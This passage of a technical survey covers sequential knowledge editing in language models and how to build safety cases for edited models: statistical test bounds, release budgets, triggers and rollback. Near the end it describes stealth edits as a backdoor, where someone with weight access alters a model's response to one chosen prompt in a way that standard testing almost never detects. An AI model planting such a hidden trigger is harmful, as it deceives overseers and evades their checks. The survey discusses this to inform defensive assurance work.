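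Despite the gaps in the theory, the results are the best available at very large scale. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 500,000 WikiBigEdit facts were edited in, 100 at a time.

| | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| UltraEdit | 69.0% | 63.6% | 52.3% |
| StableEdit | 72.4% | 66.9% | 53.8% |

Locality, measured here as accuracy on unrelated questions, rose by about 15 points. The edits may have taught the model the short answer format that the benchmark expects. That improves accuracy, but it is also a broad side effect that a measure of change would have recorded.

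UltraEdit and StableEdit are also faster than AlphaEdit, taking 0.07 and 0.10 seconds per edit on this model compared with 6 seconds. In a separate run, scores on five GLUE tasks stayed close to their original level through 30,000 edits.

### Recomputing the sequence as one batch

The batch-equivalent editor of Liu and colleagues, in their paper on sequential locate-then-edit, avoids accumulation by making the order of edits irrelevant. It measures every residual on the original weights, $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$, and keeps two running sums:

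$$A_n = \lambda C + \sum_{i\le n}k_ik_i^{\top}, \qquad B_n = \sum_{i\le n}r_ik_i^{\top}$$

MEMIT's batch solution for all $n$ edits is then $S_n = B_nA_n^{-1}$. To get it from the previous solution, note that $A_{n-1} = A_n - k_nk_n^{\top}$. Therefore

$$S_nA_n = S_{n-1}A_{n-1} + r_nk_n^{\top} = S_{n-1}A_n + (r_n - S_{n-1}k_n)\,k_n^{\top}$$

and multiplying by $A_n^{-1}$ gives

$$S_n = S_{n-1} + (r_n - S_{n-1}k_n)\,k_n^{\top}A_n^{-1}$$

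The Sherman–Morrison formula supplies the last factor from the previous inverse, so nobody has to invert a large matrix at every step:

$$k_n^{\top}A_n^{-1} = \frac{k_n^{\top}A_{n-1}^{-1}}{1+k_n^{\top}A_{n-1}^{-1}k_n}$$

The term $S_{n-1}k_n$ is what earlier edits add to the output for the new key. Subtracting it stops the editor from adding the same change twice. Suppose keys are single numbers, all equal to 1, with $\lambda C = 1$ and every residual equal to 1. The total change after each edit is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching the target of 1. Without the subtraction, the total would be $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$, which passes the target at the third edit and grows without bound.

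The bracket $r_n - S_{n-1}k_n$ equals $v_n - W_{n-1}k_n$, the residual on the current weights. An editor that penalises disturbance to past edits and uses this residual therefore follows the same formula as the batch-equivalent editor. But the batch-equivalent editor searches for the target $v_n$ on the original model.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with one CounterFact fact per step.

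| Edits | Success | Generality | Locality | MMLU | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% | 80.5% |

The model lost little general ability, if any. All the MMLU scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 questions. A two-point drop would then mean four more wrong answers, which could easily be chance.

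In the paper's LLaMA3 results, GRACE and SERAC leave the original weights unchanged but had locality scores of only 21.6% after 10,000 edits, so the score must measure accuracy on hard questions rather than how much the model changed. A batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8%, so the damage on LLaMA3 was under one point. Qwen3-8B lost at least a fifth of its correct answers between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, and its loss before 1,000 edits is unknown.

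In exact arithmetic, the recursive updates are equivalent to a batch edit, but rounding breaks this equivalence. In 32-bit arithmetic, updating both the inverse and the weights recursively gave a success rate of 81.2% after 10,000 edits, ten points below the batch. This was the fast version, which finished in 9 hours on LLaMA3, compared with 16 for MEMIT. Recomputing the inverse at each step while still updating the weights recursively gave 88.2%. Only computing $W_0 + B_nA_n^{-1}$ afresh from the original weights matched the batch, at 91.3%.

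The equivalence also requires a single edited layer, or layers edited independently. In standard MEMIT, the stored sums for higher layers go out of date. With targets from the original model, sequential success on Qwen3-8B was 89.7%, against 92.1% for the batch. Searching for each target on the current model raised sequential success to 93.8%, and on ZsRE to 98.3% against 91.3%. At least on this model, an editor that rebuilds the weights from the original ones can therefore stay stable over 10,000 edits without using targets from the original model.

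The batch formula treats all edits as true at the same time, which causes a practical problem when a fact changes more than once. In the single-number example, an edit with residual 1 followed by one with residual −1 gives $S_2 = 0$, and the model returns to its original answer. When a key is edited twice, the result lies near the average of the two targets. An operator who wants the newer fact has to subtract the older fact's terms from $A_n$ and $B_n$. This problem doesn't appear in benchmarks whose edits never contradict each other.

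### Why the tests disagree

PRUNE did well in its original tests but failed in later ones. In the norm-anchor paper, PRUNE and RECT both scored 0% on efficacy, generality and locality after all 19,086 ZsRE edits to Llama-3. On CounterFact, both scored about 50% on efficacy and neighbourhood, as a model would if its answers no longer depended on the prompt.

The results are compatible because the tests differed greatly in length. Ma and colleagues tested PRUNE over a few hundred edits at most. After 100 ZsRE edits with MEMIT, LLaMA-2's general abilities were close to zero, but with PRUNE added they were still near their original level. Delaying the decline by that much makes a difference in a short test but would not be visible after 19,086 edits. Ma and colleagues also noted that the underlying editor limits how much PRUNE can preserve. With MEND, PRUNE kept the model usable for only about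 20 edits instead of 10.

PRUNE produced no delay in the norm-anchor tests on either Llama-3 or GPT-J. Liu and colleagues used the implementation from AlphaEdit's code instead of the original, so a difference in how or how often PRUNE acts may have contributed to this result. RECT helped on GPT-J, where it lasted 2,800 edits, compared with 1,600 for MEMIT.

The number of separate updates also affects the ranking. The table shows efficacy on ZsRE for Llama-3 8B. The results for grouped edits come from *More Edits, More Stable*, and those for single edits come from the norm-anchor paper.

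| Editor | 20,000 edits in 200 updates | 19,086 edits, one per update |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.14% | 0.95% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 22.3% |
| RLEdit | 91.1% | 81.6% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 77.6% |

AlphaEdit looks nearly as good as the newer methods on one schedule and far worse on the other. The papers used different settings, and the grouped test used the instruction-tuned model, so the number of updates may not explain the whole gap.

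It can't account for every conflict. In their paper on sequential locate-then-edit, Liu and colleagues also gave RLEdit one fact at a time, on Llama-3 and ZsRE, and its success rate was 93.8% after 300 edits and zero after 6,000. RLEdit depends on a network trained beforehand, so differences in that training might explain the conflict. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence of how editors will rank on a different schedule, and someone choosing an editor should test the candidates on their own schedule, for at least as many updates as they plan to make.

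### Choosing in practice

A developer who can keep the original weights should usually recompute all edits from them as one batch for each release. The two sums take about 1 GB per edited layer for LLaMA3-8B, however many edits there are. Storing every key and residual as well, which makes it possible to withdraw an edit, takes about 3.7 GB for 10,000 edits in five layers. Recomputing once per release also makes the accurate form practical, because each layer then needs one inversion per release instead of one per edit. A short sequence of norm-anchored edits could handle facts that can't wait for the next release, and the next batch would replace those edits.

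If the model only has to give current answers to its own users, leaving the weights alone avoids accumulated change, but the edits generalise less well. In Liu and colleagues' comparison after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, the edited answer carried over to rephrased prompts 71.4% of the time with batch-equivalent AlphaEdit. For two methods that leave the weights alone, the rates were 51.2% with IKE, which puts facts into the prompt, and 13.8% with GRACE. IKE also took 1.28 seconds per edit at inference, compared with 0.32 for the edited model.

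Someone who receives an already edited model without the original weights can't compute $S_n$, rebuild the weights from a clean start, or measure the anchor length on an unedited model. They should ask for the original weights before adding their own edits.

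## Writing the guarantee into a safety case

Whoever approves an edited model needs to know which claims about it the bounds support and which assumptions those claims depend on. A safety case sets this out in writing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries later adopted it.

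### How a safety case is built

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose the claim is that an edited model still refuses to write malware, and the evidence is a test in which it refused all 3,000 requests to do so. The argument is the reasoning that connects the test result to the claim. It rests on assumptions, for example that the test requests resemble the ones users will send and that the scoring program detects refusals correctly.

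Buhl and colleagues add two components: the scope, which states which system the case covers and under what conditions, and the objectives, which define "safe enough", for instance as a maximum probability of a given harm. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe. The case has to be about outcomes, so following a good editing procedure is not enough. Buhl and colleagues also report the criticism that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, and they acknowledge little empirical evidence that the cases work.

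### When the model changes

A safety case covers a particular version of a system. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the scope to specify which changes the case already allows for and which require an updated case. Their illustrative case allows further training using up to 10% of the pre-training compute, and requires a new case once the developer has used that much.

A low-rank edit takes seconds or minutes to compute, so it would never come near that limit, even if it removed the model's refusals. This doesn't weaken the illustration's argument that the model lacks dangerous capabilities whether or not it refuses. But a safety case that relies on refusals needs triggers that depend on what changed in the weights.

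Lee and colleagues give a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed a formal change-control procedure, that safety benchmarks show no statistically significant degradation, and that running safety indicators stay within preset limits. An audit trail records who revalidated and approved the case.

The benchmark condition is too easy to meet with a small test. If the old model complies with 2 of 100 harmful requests and the edited one with 5 of 100, the difference is not statistically significant ($p \approx 0.44$), although the rate has more than doubled. Another of Lee and colleagues' patterns has a better condition, which requires the developer to show, with stated confidence, that any increase in risk is below a margin chosen beforehand. A test this small would usually not provide enough evidence to meet it.

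The pattern also allows the developer to compare each release with the one before, which lets damage accumulate. If every release may raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, the hundredth can be 10 points worse than the original without any release breaking the rule. The developer should therefore compare each edited model with the version that received the full evaluation.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires a risk-management process before a significant update to an existing model. A rank-one edit might count as significant, and its size alone doesn't determine whether it does.

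US medical-device rules offer a possible template. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers changes that a manufacturer and the regulator agree on in advance. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. A plan for edited language models could similarly list the permitted layers, sizes and purposes of edits.

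### Five claims, from firmest to weakest

| Claim | Assumption likely to fail first |
|---|---|
| Exact facts about the weights: rank, norm, layers changed | The file the evaluator checked is the one in use |
| Exactly unchanged layer outputs for listed keys | The layer still receives those exact keys |
| An average or tail bound at the layer | Users' text resembles the sample used to compute $C$ |
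| A sampled bound on changed answers | The test prompts are independent draws from what users send |
| No new dangerous behaviour | The tests would have revealed such behaviour |

The table leaves out bounds carried through the whole network, because for ordinary transformers they are too large to support any claim.

Anyone can check **facts about the weights** by subtracting one weight file from the other, without assuming anything about users or text. But the developer may later change the weights by compressing them for serving or merging in another adapter. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists lost deployment lineage, where the record of how a deployed model was produced is lost, among the failures that updates can cause. It also warns that merged adapters may no longer satisfy the safety assumptions under which evaluators tested each one.

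The safety case should state the rank of the intended edit and a limit on the norm of the rounding error. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds each entry by up to about 0.4%, so the difference between two stored matrices is the intended edit plus a small error that usually has full rank. Neither the rank nor the limit is enough to show that the edit is safe, since a rank-one edit can reverse a direction that the model uses to refuse requests.

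If $\Delta W k = 0$ for every key $k$ on a list, the edited layer returns exactly its old output for those keys, however large the edit. This can protect a whole answer if the list contains the key of every token in the prompt and in the original model's answer. The edited layer then returns its old output at every position, so every later layer receives its old input. If the model always picks the most probable token, it gives the same answer as before, unless rounding errors change which token it picks.

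This guarantee needs no Lipschitz constant. It also extends to edits in several layers if each edited layer has such a list. The lowest edited layer's outputs don't change, so the next edited layer receives the same keys as before, and the same reasoning applies to each edited layer above it.

The list can't be very long. Keys in LLaMA3-8B have 14,336 entries. If a prompt and its answer take up 200 tokens, and all their keys are linearly independent, about 70 such exchanges fill nearly every direction and leave almost no room for the edit. A developer could protect a few dozen important refusals this way, but only word for word. One extra word at the start of a prompt changes the keys of later tokens. For a changed key $k'$, all that remains is

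$$\|\Delta W k'\| \le \|\Delta W\|_2\,\|k'-k\|$$

**Averages and tails at the layer.** These cover far more text but depend on the sample, as the loss of mathematical ability after edits protected with Wikipedia text showed. The size of the sample also matters. Suppose an evaluator counts the share of keys that an edit moves by more than a chosen distance. With $N$ independent keys, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence $1-\beta$,

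$$\text{true share} \le \text{observed share} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

For 100,000 keys and 95% confidence, the added term is about 0.4 percentage points. Keys from the same document aren't independent, so the evaluator should take one key per document or accept a larger margin.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality to certify a model's performance on a stated task. The method gives every weight a lower and an upper limit and propagates these through the network to bound its outputs. An optimiser then searches for the widest limits that still guarantee a minimum accuracy. Any update within the limits meets that minimum, whatever data or training method produced it. The developer moves any update that falls outside the limits to the nearest permitted point.

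The method gave useful guarantees for small image classifiers and for classifiers of hate speech and reviews. But the bounds loosen as networks become deeper and wider, and the early layers of a deep network can be left with almost no room to change. The certificate also has to cover the worst combination of weight changes within the limits, whereas someone judging a finished edit knows which change was made.

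### What 3,000 unchanged answers establish

Let $p$ be the share of users' prompts on which an edit changes the answer. The probability that $n$ independent prompts show no change is $(1-p)^n$. An evaluator who sees no change can rule out, at 95% confidence, every $p$ for which this probability is below 5%. That leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 prompts the limit is 0.0998%, close to the 0.1% given by the approximation $3/n$. This approximation is the rule of three, which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions as a rule of thumb from emergency medicine for rare or unobserved events.

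The formula also gives the number of prompts an evaluator must test without seeing a change to support a limit $\varepsilon$. This number is $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up, which is 2,995 for $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this rule and warns that an observed rate of zero does not mean the true rate is zero. An event with a probability of 0.5% has a 0.67% chance of never occurring in 1,000 trials.

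A few changes don't make the test worthless. One change in 3,000 prompts gives a limit of about 0.16%, and five give about 0.35%.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. A sample of customer-service questions gives no limit for medical questions or for prompts written by an attacker. The limit also assumes that the results are independent, and a violation of this assumption can go unnoticed. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 30 questions, and all versions of a question pass or fail together, the test has only 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5%.

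The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a change. Requiring identical text is too strict, since rounding alone often alters a model's wording. A judge who looks for changes in meaning is more useful but will miss some. If the judge catches only half the changes, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have calibrated a system to pass the test. This can happen with edits even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 20 edits, each of which changes 0.1% of answers, and keeps one that passes. Each edit has about a 5% chance of passing, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The selected edit needs to be tested again on fresh prompts.

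### Testing 100 releases

The 5% error applies to each test separately. If 100 releases each change slightly more than 0.1% of answers, and each gets its own 3,000 prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

A case that covers all 100 releases at 95% confidence can allow each a 0.05% chance of error. Supporting the 0.1% limit then takes 7,598 unchanged answers per release. With only 3,000, the limit rises to 0.25%.

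If nobody knows how many releases there will be, the developer can allow release $i$ an error probability of $0.05/(i(i+1))$. These probabilities add up to at most 5%, however many releases follow. The test for release 100 needs about 12,200 prompts.

Looking at the results during a single test causes the same problem. Suppose an evaluator restarts the count after every changed answer and stops after 2,995 unchanged answers in a row. An edit that changes 0.1% of answers will eventually pass, after about 19,000 prompts on average.

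*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet found. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of trials, so eight such kinds in 1,000 sessions give an estimate of 0.8%. Unlike that estimate, the new bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the new bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

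The bound leaves out failures of known kinds, on the assumption that the developer can fix them or plan for them. That works if the fix is, for example, a filter that blocks the failure. But if the developer fixes each failure by editing the weights, the earlier sessions came from a different model, and the count should start again. Separate releases must also still share the total error.

### When 0.1% is too much

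If a model answers a million prompts a day, an edit could change 1,000 of those answers and still meet a 0.1% limit on changed answers. Most of the changes may be harmless, but the edit would still meet the limit if all of them were dangerous.

Severe failures need far lower limits. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objective is a probability below $10^{-7}$ per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a model answers a billion prompts a year, all equally risky, the risk per prompt has to be below $10^{-16}$. Showing this by sampling alone would take about $3 \times 10^{16}$ prompts without a failure. The safety case therefore needs other support, such as evidence that the model can't provide the dangerous help or that safeguards outside the model would stop the harm.

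Repeated attempts make small rates matter more. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start an AI agent from a prepared state at each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case compatible with this record is a success rate $p$ of about 8.8% at every milestone:

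$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.025, \qquad p^4 \approx 0.00006$$

If each failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within $B$ attempts is at most $(B-3)\,p^4$. The record then supports a 1% limit on that chance for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that limit for only 10 attempts.

Both results assume that the agent never does better in deployment than from the prepared states, and the test doesn't check this assumption. A record made before an edit also describes a different model. An edit that makes just one milestone easier could invalidate the result, so after an edit the evaluator should repeat the test at each milestone the case relies on.

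### Claiming that nothing dangerous is new

A finding of no new dangerous behaviour covers only the behaviours that someone tested. In emergent misalignment, narrow training changes a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training examples, so an edit could cause dangerous behaviour that no one thought to test for. Searching for unexpected differences between the original and edited models helps, but it can find only differences that the prompts bring out.

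Results can be unstable even for behaviours on the list. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the safety benchmark or the evaluator that scores the answers. It also cites evidence that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, substantially affects measured safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls for repeating the fine-tuning, generation and scoring under the various settings available to users.

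A developer can defend a narrower claim, for example that compliance with five named kinds of harmful request rose by no more than one percentage point, at three temperatures and according to two scoring methods. This claim doesn't cover untested behaviours, and the developer should state that in the safety case.

### A guarantee for very narrow edits

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, prove a guarantee for edits designed to respond to one chosen prompt. Their selectivity theorem limits the probability that some other prompt activates the edit. It uses the intrinsic dimension $n$ of the model's features, which measures how easy it is to separate the features of random prompts:

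$$n = -1 - \log_2 P\left(\langle x-y,\, y\rangle \ge \delta\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the features of two random prompts, and $\delta$ depends on how selective the edit is. The theorem states that

$$P(\text{a random prompt activates the edit}) \le 2^{-(1+n)/2}$$

Substituting the definition of $n$ turns the right-hand side into the square root of $P(\langle x-y, y\rangle \ge \delta)$. If one random pair in a million fails to separate, at most one random prompt in a thousand activates the edit. An intrinsic dimension of 20 limits the share of random prompts that activate the edit to 0.07%, and a dimension of 40 limits it to less than one in a million.

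Sutton and colleagues tested 1,000 edits from each of two datasets, one at a time, in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4b. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompts in the dataset activated the edits. The guarantee is weak in early layers because their intrinsic dimension is low.

The theorem doesn't cover ROME or MEMIT, whose updates affect nearly every key. Sutton and colleagues say it doesn't appear possible to guarantee that such edits leave a model's overall performance intact. Even for the edits the theorem covers, the probability refers to prompts drawn from a stated distribution, so the guarantee offers no protection against someone who knows the chosen prompt.

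Selective edits are also useful to attackers. Sutton and colleagues warn that someone with access to a model's weights could change its response to a single prompt, and that conventional testing would be very unlikely to reveal the change. The consequences could be severe if the model runs code or writes to a database. If one in a billion user prompts is the chosen prompt, a malicious edit with no other effects has a 99.9997% chance of passing the 3,000-prompt test.

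The fact that an edit has few side effects is therefore not evidence that it is benign. The safety case must also document who made the edit, why they made it, and who has had access to the weights since the last trusted copy.

### Undoing an edit

Subtracting a stored $\Delta W$ from the edited matrix restores $W$ in exact arithmetic, but if $W + \Delta W$ was rounded to 16 bits, subtraction doesn't restore every entry. Keeping a copy of the original matrix avoids this problem. For LLaMA3-8B the copy takes up only 117 MB per edited layer, so there is no good reason to delete it. A cryptographic hash lets a reviewer confirm that the copy hasn't changed.

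Removing an early edit from a sequence is harder. Suppose the matrix is a single number, initially 0, and the key is 1. The first edit raises the output to 1, and the second adds 2 to reach its target of 3. Subtracting the first edit leaves 2, which is neither the original value nor the second target. The developer should recompute the remaining edits from the original weights.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study how to reverse an edit when nobody recorded it or kept the original matrix. They compute the SVD of the edited matrix and remove the components with the largest singular values, which they expect the edit to dominate. The table shows the best results for single ROME edits. An answer counts as restored if its next token matches the original model's.

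| Model | Components deleted | Original answer restored | Edited answer remains | KL divergence from the original, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 → 1.62 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Youssef and colleagues chose the best number of components using the same 310 edits they report results on. The method works best where the edit stands out. In GPT2-XL, the top component of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was about 0.20, so the method had to delete more components, which also removed whatever else they stored.

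The repaired Llama 3 models did about as well as the edited ones on six general tasks. That comparison shows the repair caused little further harm, but not that it restored the original model. A next-token KL divergence of 0.60 is large for a model that is supposed to have been restored.

Other editors are harder to reverse. The best reversal rates for MEMIT were 55% on Qwen2.5-7B and 75% on Mistral-7B. Reversing single AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3 worked 64% of the time, but this required deleting 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix. After 1,000 MEMIT edits in one batch, the method restored 47% to 67% of the original answers, depending on the model.

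Youssef and colleagues also trained models to infer the new answer from the edited weights alone. The models succeeded on 91% to 99% of ROME edits similar to those in training, but on less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits. Later work, such as *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), studies how to reverse edits selectively. These methods can help investigate a model of unknown origin, but a safety case shouldn't rely on them for rollback when the original weights are so easy to store.

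### A model argument

Suppose a company runs an 8-billion-parameter assistant that answers customers' questions in text and has no access to tools. The company has fully evaluated version 0. It corrects outdated facts by editing one layer, and for each release it recomputes all the edits from version 0 as one batch. The safety case covers up to 100 releases. The limits below are illustrative, and the company would have to set its own from tests on its own model.

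The main claim is that the current release is no less safe than version 0 for text-only customer service, within stated margins. The claim has five parts.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Only one matrix differs from version 0, by the recorded edit and rounding error | Hashes of the served files and the norm of the difference | The company serves a different file |
| Thirty important refusals are word for word the same | Zero change for every key in those exchanges, and a rerun of the prompts | A user words the request differently |
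| The layer's output moves by at most 5% of its typical length on ordinary text | The total edit, and a covariance computed from customer conversations | Customers start writing about other things |
| At most 0.1% of answers on unedited subjects change in meaning | No changes in 7,598 fresh prompts for each release | Related prompts, or a judge who misses changes |
| Compliance with named kinds of harmful request rises by at most one percentage point | Tests against version 0 in several settings, with a search for unexpected differences | A dangerous behaviour that no test covers |

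These margins don't rule out a rare catastrophe, so the safety case also relies on evidence that version 0 lacked the capabilities to cause one and that the edits haven't added them.

**Budget.** The company measures the cumulative change at the edited layer as

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_n\,C\,S_n^{\top})}{\operatorname{tr}(W_0\,C\,W_0^{\top})}} \le 0.05$$

where $S_n$ is the total difference between release $n$ and version 0. On the same scale, each release may differ from the one before by at most 0.0005. By the triangle inequality, 100 releases then stay within the budget even if all their changes point the same way. If the changes don't overlap at all, the total is only 0.005.

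The company also limits the total chance of statistical error over all 100 releases to 5% for the tests for changed answers and another 5% for the tests for harmful requests. If the assumptions behind both sets of conclusions are true, the conclusions all hold together with at least 90% confidence.

**Triggers.** The company repeats the full evaluation if any of the following happens:

- A release exceeds its own allowance or the cumulative budget.
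- The update for a single fact is more than ten times as large as the median so far.
- An edit changes another layer, comes from a different editing method or has a purpose other than correcting a fact.
- One of the thirty refusals changes, or a test finds a new kind of harmful answer.
- The assistant gains tools, a new language or a new group of users.
- Someone finds a jailbreak that works on the current release but not on version 0.
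- The company reaches release 100.

Some experimental evidence supports the limit on single updates. *Rebuilding ROME* shows that in a typical run of ROME's original code on GPT-J, one edit produces a very large update and an immediate loss of performance on other tasks. The limit would catch such an edit before release. Catching damage that builds up over many ordinary edits requires the cumulative budget and the behavioural tests.

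**Rollback.** The company keeps version 0 and the last approved release ready to run, and practises switching between them. If a trigger reveals a problem in live use, the company restores the last approved release before investigating, or version 0 if earlier releases might have the same problem. In the meantime, it can put urgent corrections in the prompt, although these have side effects too. Rollback can't recall answers that customers have already received, so the company also logs which release produced each answer.
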